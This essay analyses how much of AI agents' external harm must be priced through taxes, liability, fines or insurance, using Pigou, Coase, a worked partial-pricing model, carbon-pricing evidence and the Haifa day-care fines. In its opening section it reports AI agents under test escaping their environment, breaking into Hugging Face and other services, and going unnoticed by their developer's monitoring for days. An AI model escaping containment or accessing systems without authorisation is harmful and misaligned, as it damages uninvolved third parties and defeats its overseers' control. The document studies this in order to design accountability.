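# How Much of an AI Agent's Harm Must Be Priced Before Private Incentives Follow Social Outcomes

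## What a harm price is, and what AI agents' harms cost their makers today

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little step-by-step supervision. When an agent damages people who neither sold it nor bought its services, and nobody compensates them, economists call the damage an external harm. A harm price is the amount the responsible firm must expect to pay for one more unit of that harm, through a tax, an award of damages, a fine or an insurance premium. Economists have recommended such prices for about a century, mostly for pollution, reasoning that a firm that pays for the damage it does will take as much care as the damage warrants. Real harm prices usually cover only part of the damage. Researchers have written a lot about how large that part must be to align a firm's interests with the public's in the case of carbon,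 but much less in the case of AI agents.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models as agents on a set of hacking exercises. The models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July (Reuters, *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026).

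OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had already seen models in testing reach the open internet in late May, and the tests continued despite an alert in June.

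The first harm fell on Hugging Face, whose staff had to contain the intrusion and work out what had happened. They used an AI model to go through more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. OpenAI later found that its agents had breached four other services. The chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the agents had also reached one of Modal's customers.

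OpenAI itself spent 3 million hours of computing time on its investigation. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, valued that time at between $4 million and $15 million, with about $7 million as a safe guess. OpenAI may have diverted some of that computing time from research it would have paid for anyway. Forlini also expected the incident to affect the share price at OpenAI's planned stock-market listing. Such costs give a company a reason to be careful, but they depend on how much attention an incident draws and do not help the people it harms.

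Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the full records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power so that the platform's community could build cyber defences. The $100 million is not an estimate of Hugging Face's loss. When The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared in late July, OpenAI had not publicly committed to either request, and Delangue had not sued. A different party filed a lawsuit in September, but it does not seek damages.

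### Private cost, social cost and one more unit

The private cost of a test is what the firm itself pays: computing, staff time and any charge it expects to face. The social cost is the private cost plus the external harm. Both matter at the margin, meaning for one more test run. After the June alert, OpenAI had to choose whether to carry on with the next run, and the social cost of that run included the extra risk it created for companies like Hugging Face. A firm that expects to pay outsiders nothing leaves that risk out when it adds up its costs.

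Suppose another week of monitoring costs a firm $10,000 and lowers the expected harm to outsiders by $50,000. Society gains $40,000 on net if the firm does it, but a firm that faces no harm price loses $10,000. Now suppose the firm must pay a fraction of the harm, called the priced share and written *s*, where 0 is no price and 1 is a full price. The monitoring then saves the firm *s* × $50,000, so it pays for itself once *s* passes 0.2. If the same monitoring cost $40,000, society would still gain from it, but *s* would have to pass 0.8 before the firm did.

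The British economist Arthur Pigou made the classic case for charging the full amount in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A firm expands an activity until the benefit it gets from one more unit equals its cost. If each unit also harms outsiders, the firm does too much, because it doesn't count that harm. Pigou's remedy was a tax on the activity. Let *B*, *C* and *H* be the firm's benefit, its cost and the external harm, all depending on the amount of activity *q*, and let a prime mark the change from one more unit. Without the tax, the firm chooses *q* so that *B′* = *C′*, while the best level for society is where *B′* = *C′* + *H′*. A tax per unit equal to *H′* at that best level leads the firm to choose it. The tax has to match the harm of the last unit, which can be well above or below the average harm per unit.

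Ronald Coase, another British economist, replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the tax may be unnecessary. In a simplified version of Coase's example, a rancher's cattle trample $100 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops, and a fence would cost $60. If the law makes the rancher pay for the crops, the rancher builds the fence. If it doesn't, the farmer can offer the rancher, say, $80 to build it, and both gain. The fence gets built either way, and the law determines only who ends up poorer. Coase also pointed out that the victim sometimes has the cheapest remedy, such as planting something else or fencing the field.

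All of this assumes that bargaining costs little, which Coase stressed is often untrue. The rancher and the farmer know each other and can see the cattle. Before July 2026, neither Hugging Face nor the other services that the agents reached had any reason to single out OpenAI's test programme as something to bargain over. Delangue's demand for computing power resembles an offer in a negotiation, but it came after the harm, from a party with no agreed right to enforce. Agents that act across the open internet can hurt almost anyone, so their makers cannot strike a deal with each possible victim in advance. The remaining option is for someone outside to impose a charge.

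### Four ways to charge, before the harm or after it

A tax is the most direct form of harm price. A government chooses a charge base, the quantity it taxes, and sets a rate per unit. Under liability, courts order a firm to compensate its victims. A firm pays a fine to the state, usually for breaking a rule, and can owe one even if nobody was hurt. An insurer agrees to pay a firm's damages and charges premiums in advance for what it expects those damages to cost. Premiums work as a harm price only if the insurer lowers them for firms that take more care. They also require a liability to insure and an insurer willing to cover it, and some insurers now exclude AI from their policies.

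A firm pays taxes and premiums on expected harm, before anything has happened, and damages on actual harm, afterwards. If each run of a task has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 million of harm, the expected harm is $5,000 a run. A tax would charge the firm $5,000 for every run, while a court would charge it $5 million for a run that caused the harm and nothing for the others. A firm that treats a small chance of a large loss as equal to its average has the same incentive to take care under both, provided that courts always hold it liable and it can always pay.

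Setting a charge before any harm occurs requires an estimate of the risk, which may be badly wrong for a new technology. A charge set afterwards can be based on the actual damage, but it depends on someone noticing the harm, tracing it and winning a case. A single outcome may also reveal little about the risk, as the Hugging Face breach shows. The law professor Keith Porcaro called the reported loss of data "fairly benign" because it consisted of answers to a hacking benchmark. If a court charged OpenAI for that loss alone, OpenAI would pay far less than the damage the same lapse might have done at a bank or a hospital. Damages match expected harm only over many incidents, and only if courts also collect in the worst ones.

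Carbon dioxide is the best-studied comparison because governments have priced it since the early 1990s and economists have measured how firms responded. Unlike agents' harms, tonnes of carbon dioxide are easy to count and all do the same damage to the climate.

### What the law charges now

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, brought the September lawsuit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it had to divert to the hack. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not a party to the suit.

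LASST's complaint uses the language of economics in places, attacking "OpenAI's insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). But a court order would forbid conduct without putting a figure on the harm, and California's Unfair Competition Law, under which LASST sued, does not offer private plaintiffs damages. If LASST wins, OpenAI will face a prohibition backed by penalties for contempt. That may well change how the company tests its models, but it will not set a price for each additional unit of risk.

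Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. People who seek damages must still prove the rest of their case, including that the AI caused their loss. In most American cases they must also prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. OpenAI's liability may therefore depend on whether the breach was the first autonomous cyberattack, as Delangue says, or the result of a badly configured test environment, as some security researchers say. A configuration error looks like carelessness, but if no reasonable precaution would have stopped the escape, OpenAI might pay nothing for the same harm to Hugging Face.

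In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes closing that gap with strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for harm however careful it was. American courts already apply the rule to blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste, which remain dangerous despite every precaution. Strict liability comes closer to a full price in Pigou's sense because it includes the harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. It would also spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means in frontier AI research. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, and that extending it to stolen data would be no "slam-dunk".

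States have also gone to court. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. This too would be an order, not a price. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Much of the alleged harm is to ChatGPT's own users, who are parties to the transaction, while the victims of a violent user are third parties.

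The main change in Europe is the revised Product Liability Directive, which the European Union adopted in October 2024. It applies to products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was negligent. Courts may presume the defect or the causal link where the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but only for natural persons, and it excludes property and data that people use solely for work. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it because it is a company. The directive also covers only products that a firm has put on the market or into service, and a research prototype carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation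 security incident* (2026) describes that prototype as "never intended for public release".

Courts can also use older law to hold AI makers liable for some harms. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. The judges rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

### What the proposed taxes would charge

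American politicians spent much of 2026 proposing taxes on AI. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorted the options by who would pay, from data centre operators to employers. But under the existing tax system, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit, and many states exempt data centres from sales tax. Such breaks lower the private cost of computing whether or not it does harm.

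The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), an American research group, distinguished three aims for a federal AI tax: sharing the gains more fairly, addressing specific harms, and giving the public a stake in AI companies. Only a tax aimed at specific harms can be a harm price, and only if the amount owed rises and falls with the harm. The leading proposals do poorly by that standard.

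| Tax | What it charges | Does the bill follow the harm that agents do to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Greg Casar's token tax | Tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure use | Loosely: harmless and harmful use pay alike |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's share tax | Half the shares of leading AI companies, once | No: later conduct cannot change it |
| Senator Ron Wyden's excise tax | New data centres | No: it is meant for affected communities and workers |
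| Emissions tax or water fee, from Ramzanali's list | A data centre's pollution or water use | No, though it does follow environmental harm |
| Layoff tax, from Ramzanali's list | Job cuts | No: it follows lost jobs |

Casar's bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts", as its co-sponsor Sara Jacobs explained in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Bill Gates has also suggested taxing tokens, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. Lost jobs are serious, but economists usually distinguish losses that come through wages and prices from external harm in Pigou's sense, because what one party loses another gains. Sanders's plan would put the shares in a public fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund, according to TaxProf Blog's *How to Tax AI*. It might raise a lot of money, but it would not change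 the companies' incentives to take care.

None of the 34 options on Ramzanali's list is a charge on an agent's break-ins, frauds or other damage. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complained that the debate had jumped to "which tax?" before anyone had settled what lawmakers were trying to achieve. Liability is therefore the only one of the four instruments that now comes close to pricing the harms agents do to outsiders.

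### Whether liability can stand in for regulation

Some people think liability is enough. The columnist Andy Kessler argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in September that it is "much more effective than regulation at pushing companies to be safe". His evidence in *The Real AI Fear* (Kessler, 2026) comes from cars. BMW and Mercedes won approval in Germany in 2024 for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road. In 2026 both paused them in favour of systems that keep the driver in charge. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is convinced that the real reason was liability, because a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash under the eyes-off systems and the driver for a crash under the others.

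If Kessler is right, the example shows that firms respond to the prospect of damages, but not that anyone is safer. The carmakers would have avoided paying damages by selling a product whose crashes somebody else pays for, whether or not that product crashes less.

*Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks took a similar position that month. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but denies that this is an argument against regulation, since aviation has both liability and regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added the examples of cars, drugs and financial services, where government sets standards, verifies that firms meet them, requires firms to report incidents and also holds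 firms liable.

Marcus had already debated this with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley asked why Congress should not simply let people sue, arguing that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee and that the threat of a huge lawsuit is a powerful tool. Marcus answered that a case can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. By Marcus's account, Hawley now supports both liability and regulation. Marcus overstates the case in writing that "liability is pointless" without the right regulation, because the German court needed no new AI statute to hold Google liable.

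*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the American economist Steven Shavell, explains much of what divides the two camps. Liability works better where firms understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets firms choose the safeguards, while regulation works better where a firm could not pay for the harm it might do or would probably escape a suit. AI agents fit both cases. OpenAI knew far more about its tests than any regulator could have. But Hugging Face did not know whom to blame until OpenAI came forward, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* shows, and a developer that had kept quiet might never have faced a claim. A legal duty to report such incidents, which is on Kornbluh's list, would tell victims whom to sue.

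## How much of the gain a partial price secures

Courts and tax offices that charge for agents' harm will probably charge too little, because some of the harm goes unnoticed and some is hard to value. But under simple assumptions, a price that covers half the harm still secures three-quarters of the benefit of a full price.

### A firm with two million tasks a month

Suppose a firm's agents carry out *x* million tasks a month. The firm does the most valuable tasks first, so each further task is worth less. After paying for computing and staff, the firm gains 2 − *x* dollars from one more task, which is $1 at one million tasks and nothing at two million. Each task also causes an expected $0.80 of harm to outsiders, because a small fraction of tasks end in something like a break-in or a fraud.

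With no harm price, the firm adds tasks until the next one would earn nothing, so it runs 2 million a month. Total welfare is highest at 1.2 million, where one more task earns the firm $0.80 and costs outsiders $0.80. Each of the 800,000 tasks beyond that level costs outsiders more than it earns the firm. The net loss per task ranges from almost nothing to $0.80 and averages $0.40, for a total of $320,000 a month. This is the gain from full pricing, the improvement in total welfare when the priced share *s* rises from 0 to 1.

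If the firm is charged $0.40 a task, half the harm, it stops at 1.6 million tasks, where one more is worth $0.40 to it. That is still 400,000 tasks too many, but the worst of these has a net cost of $0.40 and the average one $0.20, so the monthly loss falls to $80,000. Charging for half the harm therefore removes half of the excess tasks and three-quarters of the loss. At $0.80 a task, the firm stops at 1.2 million and the loss disappears. The charge itself is not a loss, because someone else receives what the firm pays.

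The same steps work whenever the firm's gain from one more task follows a straight line, *a* − *bx*, where *x* is the number of tasks and each task does harm *h*. If the firm pays a share *s* of that harm, it chooses *x* = (*a* − *sh*)/*b*, which is (1 − *s*)*h*/*b* more tasks than the best level of (*a* − *h*)/*b*. On the last of these extra tasks, the harm exceeds the benefit by (1 − *s*)*h*. The loss is half the product of those two quantities, or (1 − *s*)²*h*²/(2*b*), compared with *h*²/(2*b*) when there is no price. A partial price therefore leaves (1 − *s*)² of the original loss and secures 1 − (1 − *s*)² of the gain from full pricing.

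| Priced share | Price per task | Tasks a month (millions) | Monthly loss | Share of the gain secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 2.0 | $320,000 | 0% |
| 0.25 | $0.20 | 1.8 | $180,000 | 44% |
| 0.5 | $0.40 | 1.6 | $80,000 | 75% |
| 0.68 | $0.54 | 1.46 | $33,000 | 90% |
| 0.8 | $0.64 | 1.36 | $12,800 | 96% |
| 1 | $0.80 | 1.2 | $0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | $1.20 | 0.8 | $80,000 | 75% |
| 2 | $1.60 | 0.4 | $320,000 | 0% |

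Economists call the loss a Harberger triangle, after Arnold Harberger. They very rarely measured such losses before his papers, according to *Three Sides of Harberger Triangles*. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) derives a general version for taxes on many products at once. For a single product, the loss is half the slope of demand times the square of the gap between the tax and the harm. In the example, raising the price by a dollar removes a million tasks, so a gap of $0.40 costs half of 1,000,000 × 0.40², or $80,000.

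The slope *b* affects how many dollars are at stake but not the share of the gain that a price secures. Someone setting a price can therefore calculate that share without knowing how strongly the firm will respond.

The first cents of a price bring the largest gains because they remove the worst tasks. Raising the price from zero to $0.10 gains society $75,000 a month, while raising it from $0.70 to $0.80 gains $5,000. If each extra cent is equally hard to legislate, the last third of the price may not be worth the effort.

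Even so, private and social incentives fully coincide only at *s* = 1. At *s* = 0.8, the firm still profits from 160,000 tasks a month that do more harm than good. Their total net harm is small because each task's harm only slightly exceeds its benefit.

Even under full pricing, outsiders still suffer $960,000 of harm a month at 1.2 million tasks, and the firm pays $960,000 for it.

### Charging too much

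The loss depends on the square of the gap, so a price that is too high does as much damage as one that is too low by the same amount. A price of $1.20 is $0.40 too high and costs society $80,000 a month, the same as a price of $0.40. At $1.20, the firm forgoes 400,000 tasks worth more than the harm they would do. Charging double the harm is as bad as charging nothing, and charging more than double is worse. Banning the firm's agents would cost $720,000 a month, because it would also stop the tasks worth far more than $0.80.

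Overcharging by a given number of cents loses as much of the gain as undercharging by the same number. Errors of the same proportion are not symmetric, because charging half the true harm still secures 75% of the gain, whereas charging twice the true harm secures none of it. A regulator who knows the harm only to within a factor of two therefore has some reason to set the price towards the low end of that range.

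Under the straight-line assumption, a regulator who is unsure of the harm does best to charge the average of the possible harms, not the lowest figure anyone has proposed. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be $0.40 or $1.20 a task. If the regulator charges the average, $0.80, the price is off by $0.40 whichever figure is right, and the loss is $80,000. If the regulator charges $0.40, the loss is zero in one case and $320,000 in the other, or $160,000 on average. With no price the average loss is $400,000, so charging the average secures 80% of the expected gain.

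### Safeguards and automation

So far the firm has responded only by running fewer tasks, but it can also make each task safer. The same rule can apply if the charge falls when the harm falls. Suppose a hundred safeguards each avert $50,000 of harm, like the monitoring in the earlier example, and their costs are spread evenly from zero to $50,000. A firm charged for half the harm buys the fifty that cost less than $25,000. Society gains an average of $37,500 from each of those and would have gained an average of only $12,500 from each of the other fifty, so half the price again secures three-quarters of the gain.

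Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, expect this kind of response from a tax on data centres' use of water and electricity. They write that the tax might not reduce the number of data centres but could push AI companies to train models more efficiently and use recycled water for cooling. A flat charge per task would give firms no similar incentive to improve safety, because a firm that bought a safeguard would owe as much as before.

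The squared rule also holds in a recent model of AI and jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of *N* identical firms, each deciding how much of its workforce to replace with AI. Workers who lose their jobs spend less on what the industry sells. The firm that lays them off keeps all the wage savings but bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. Competition thus works like a partial price with *s* = 1/*N*. The difficulty of automating each further task rises linearly, so the firms' joint loss per firm is proportional to (1 − 1/*N*)² as long as they automate some tasks but not all. This loss is 25% as large with two firms as with a very large number of firms, and 64% as large with five.

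For one set of illustrative numbers, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms in a very competitive industry automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly. They compare six remedies, including retraining, a universal basic income and a tax on capital income. Only a tax equal to all the lost sales that a firm causes but does not bear itself brings automation down to the best level. Retraining and giving workers shares in the company only narrow the gap, but by the squared rule, that could still bring a large gain.

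The model depends on displaced workers not replacing their lost income elsewhere, and the harm it describes falls on rival firms and workers, not on the victims of an agent's break-in. It supports the arithmetic of partial pricing but cannot be used to estimate the size of agents' harms.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that firms respond smoothly, cutting back a little for each cent added to the price. Jacobsen and colleagues treat the squared formula as an approximation when that response is not a straight line, and it is most accurate when the price is close to the full harm. A partial price does better than the rule predicts if most ways to cut harm become worthwhile at a low price, and worse if they become worthwhile only near the full price. In the extreme case, where the firm can only do something or not do it, a price slightly too low may change nothing.

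It also treats *h* as fixed, so that the two-millionth task does as much harm as the first. If harm per task instead rises linearly with the number of tasks, a partial price still secures the same share of the gain, provided that *s* is the price divided by the harm of one more task at the best level, which is also the measure of harm used to set Pigou's tax.

A more serious restriction is the assumption that every task does the same harm. Suppose instead that half of the tasks do $0.40 of harm each and the other half $1.20. A flat charge of $0.80 matches the average harm but is off by $0.40 on every task, which leaves a loss of $80,000 out of $400,000. The calculation is the same as for a regulator unsure which figure is true, but here more research into the average would not reduce the loss.

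The loss from such averaging varies widely in real markets. Jacobsen and colleagues studied American fuel-economy rules, which act like a tax based on a car's official fuel consumption. Two models with the same rating can emit very different amounts over their lifetimes because one lasts longer. Measured against a flat tax per car, the rules secured only about a quarter to a third of the benefit of a tax matched to each model's lifetime emissions. When the researchers looked instead at errors in the laboratory tests behind the ratings, they found that a policy based on the flawed ratings secured more than 95% of the benefit. Agents' tasks probably differ from one another more than cars do, since summarising a document and managing a company's servers carry very different risks.

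Three further assumptions concern the firm and its market. First, there must be no other distortion. A tax break on data centres worth $0.20 a task to the firm would cancel half of a $0.40 charge, and the firm would run 1.8 million tasks instead of 1.6 million. Second, the firm must be solvent, because a company that could not pay a large award will not fully take it into account. Third, somebody must know *h*, or nobody can tell what share of it a given price represents.

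### What partial carbon prices have done

Carbon pricing is the largest practical test of partial pricing. Governments now run 87 carbon taxes and trading systems, which cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, about double the level of a decade ago. The OECD's *Carbon pricing mechanisms are evolving* (2025) reports that coverage in 79 countries rose from 15% of emissions in 2018 to almost 27% in 2023. Trading systems accounted for nearly all of that growth.

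Carbon prices vary widely around the average. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, found that emitters pay nothing for 71% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and more than $10 a tonne for less than 10%. About 5% are priced at $65 to $90, mostly because of the EU's emissions trading system (EU ETS), and less than 0.5% are priced above $100. The World Bank cautions that prices in different schemes are not directly comparable, because the schemes differ in what they cover and how they compensate firms.

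Suppose a tonne does $100 of harm, which is below most central estimates. The average price on covered emissions is then a priced share of about 0.2. By the squared rule, tonnes priced at $65 to $90 yield 88% to 99% of their possible gain, while those priced below $10 yield less than a fifth. If every tonne responded alike, the world as a whole would get about a tenth of the gain from full pricing.

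Much of the shortfall comes from emissions with no price at all. In the running example, a half price on every task secures 75% of the gain, while a full price on a randomly chosen half of the tasks secures only 50%, even though both cover half of the harm. Spreading a given amount of underpricing evenly is better than concentrating it.

Those figures come from the rule, and testing it requires evidence of what emitters did. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) screened 16,748 studies and kept 80 that estimated how a carbon price had changed emissions. Most of them compared places or firms that faced a price with similar ones that did not. The 80 studies provided 483 estimates for 21 carbon-pricing schemes.

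The researchers found statistically significant reductions in 17 of the 21 schemes, of 5% to 21% relative to what emissions would otherwise have been. The average across schemes was 10.4%. Journals tend to publish striking results more readily than null ones, which can inflate the average, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the estimates that had enough statistical power, about 30% of them. The range fell to between 4% and 15%, and the average to 6.8%. They also judged that 46% of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but leaving those out barely changed the average.

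Low carbon prices reduced emissions. Most of the schemes charged $24 a tonne or less on average over the years studied, and some charged less than $10. This is strong evidence that a carbon price doesn't have to approach the full harm to have an effect.

The studies are much weaker evidence for the squared rule itself, because they measured emissions and the rule concerns welfare. In the running example, charging half the full price cuts tasks by only 20% but secures three-quarters of the gain, because the full price would cut them by only 40%. Converting a 6.8% cut in emissions into a share of the gain would likewise require knowing how far emissions would fall at the full price. Fewer than ten of the studies covered schemes with average prices above $30. According to *Carbon pricing works*, a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, the results do not yet reflect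 the recent steep rise in carbon prices.

Schemes with higher prices did not achieve larger cuts either. China's eight pilot trading systems charged less than $8 a tonne on average and cut emissions by 13.1%. The EU ETS charged about $20 and cut them by 7.3%, and British Columbia's tax charged $18 and cut them by 5.4%. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues think China's cut was larger probably because cutting emissions is cheaper there and its firms faced fewer other energy taxes beforehand. A scheme in the north-eastern United States had the largest estimated effect, with an average price of only $3. It started around when shale gas became cheap, which made it easier for power companies to burn less coal.

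None of this contradicts the rule, which compares different prices for the same firms. In the data, 91% of the variation in price is between schemes, so the meta-analysis could hardly detect what happens when a single scheme raises its price. Only nine of the studies estimated that directly, and they found that higher prices bring further cuts. Similarly, research on fuel prices in general finds that, in the long run, people use between 0.31% and 0.85% less fuel for each 1% rise in its price.

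Emitters may also respond to a new carbon price partly because they expect stricter policy later and start to adapt at once. Evidence from the Chinese province of Guangdong suggests that this happened there. If so, part of the effect comes from having a price at all, and raising the price tenfold would bring much less than ten times the cut in emissions. The schemes that researchers have studied may also be unrepresentative, since 18 of the 38 in place by 2015 had no study of their effect on emissions.

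No government has yet charged for AI agents' harm by the unit, so there is no comparable record for them. The carbon results give some reason to expect that even a low price would change what firms do, but that depends on firms having cheap ways to reduce the harm, as the power companies did once gas was cheap. OpenAI seems to have had at least one cheap option in June 2026, when it could have paused its tests after the first alert.

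## When a price slightly too low changes nothing

The squared rule assumes that a firm takes a little more care for each cent added to the price. But some safeguards can't be added gradually. For example, a partly built sealed network for testing agents wouldn't contain them.

### Safeguards that firms buy whole or not at all

Suppose a sealed network costs $300,000 and prevents $500,000 of expected harm to outsiders, so society gains $200,000 if the firm builds it. A firm that pays a share *s* of the harm saves *s* × $500,000 by building, which covers the cost only if *s* is at least 0.6. At 0.59 the firm would save $295,000, which is $5,000 less than the network costs, so it doesn't build, just as it wouldn't if it paid for none of the harm. At 0.6 society gets the full $200,000, and a higher share doesn't increase that gain.

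The threshold price for a safeguard is its cost divided by the harm it prevents, so a firm facing a nearly full price skips only safeguards that cost nearly as much as the harm they prevent, or more. A network that costs $450,000 and prevents $500,000 of harm would need a price of 0.9, but society would lose only $50,000 if the firm did without it. The loss from any one missed safeguard is at most the unpriced share of the harm it would have prevented. At *s* = 0.59, the most society could lose from a missed safeguard that prevents $500,000 of harm is 41% of that amount, or $205,000.

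The squared rule applies again if a hundred firms face the same choice and their costs are spread evenly from zero to $500,000. At 0.59, the 59 firms with the lowest costs build the network, and society gets 83% of the possible gain.

With only a few firms, the gain still rises in steps as the price increases. Suppose three developers' networks would cost $150,000, $310,000 and $450,000, which gives thresholds of 0.3, 0.62 and 0.9. At a price of 0.3, the developer with the lowest cost pays for its network, which secures 59% of the possible gain. Doubling the price to 0.6 changes nothing, but raising it to 0.62 brings the share to 92%. A handful of companies train the most capable models. They use similar methods and hire from the same pool of engineers, so their thresholds may be closer together than in this example, and a price could be too low for all of them at once.

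A regulator who has no idea what a safeguard costs can still use the squared rule as an average over the possibilities. But if a single developer's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $500,000, a price of 0.59 has a 41% chance of achieving nothing. The regulator could reduce this risk by finding out what the few most important safeguards cost before choosing the price. If one of them is clearly worth having and the price is slightly too low to make the developer adopt it, the regulator could require it.

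### The day-care fines

Low charges have sometimes made behaviour worse. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. A teacher had to stay with the children when parents came after closing time. Six of the centres, chosen at random, fined parents 10 shekels (then about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, from the start of week 5 until the start of week 17.

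| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that parents learned from the fine how little lateness would be punished. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they may have feared that a centre would eventually expel their child. Then they learned that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew that after the centres dropped the fine. The second is that the fine changed which norm parents applied. They may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy.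 This explanation needs a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to account for lateness staying high after the fine ended.

More lateness is not necessarily worse in Pigou's sense. A babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so 10 shekels may have been close to the full price of the teacher's time. Parents who paid it may have valued the extra minutes at more than the teacher's time was worth. But the money went to the centre's owner, not to the teachers, who bore the harm.

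Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, found a similar pattern with rewards. They gave 160 students a test of 50 questions and a fixed fee for taking part. Students with no further payment answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. The average was 23.1 for those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer and 34.7 for those who earned one shekel. Paying three shekels brought no further improvement. Gneezy and Rustichini also observed pairs of teenagers collecting for charity. The pairs raised an average of 239 shekels when unpaid, 154 when they could keep 1% and 219 when they could keep 10%.

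The drop in test scores at the lowest rate of pay was significant only at the 10% level. Much of it came from students who hardly tried. Of the 40 students on the lowest rate, 11 answered fewer than 16 questions correctly, against 6 of the 40 who earned nothing per answer. Leaving those students out shrinks the gap to 2.4 questions, which could easily be chance. Another 53 students, whose own earnings depended on a test-taker's score, chose between offering a tenth of a shekel per answer and offering nothing, and 46 of them chose to pay. People who set incentives may well not expect a small one to backfire.

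### Doubts about the result, and whether firms respond like parents

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein questioned the day-care data in *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005). According to the extracts in *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, he found that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy, and he could not speak to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres with some changes Rubinstein had suggested, this time tracking each family. Lateness rose again after the fine began and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before.

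Other evidence is mixed. Respondents to online surveys describing the same situation said a fine would make them come late less often, but what people say in a survey is weaker evidence than what they do. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives* (2024) again found that students collected less for charity when their pay was low than when they weren't paid. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (Chao, 2017) reported a related effect among donors, which another team reproduced in 2024.

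*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) helps explain why results differ. The experiment paid people to take on a task that they could later abandon, leaving a partner with extra work. Depending on their group, those who abandoned it owed the partner nothing, a small amount or an amount proportional to the work. Average performance was the same in all three groups because the payments made considerate people less reliable and selfish people more reliable. When the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, considerate people also became more reliable, presumably because they saw it as a penalty rather than the price of breaking a promise. In *Fee vs Fine*, a charge similarly weakened some participants' restraint and led others to stop taking money.

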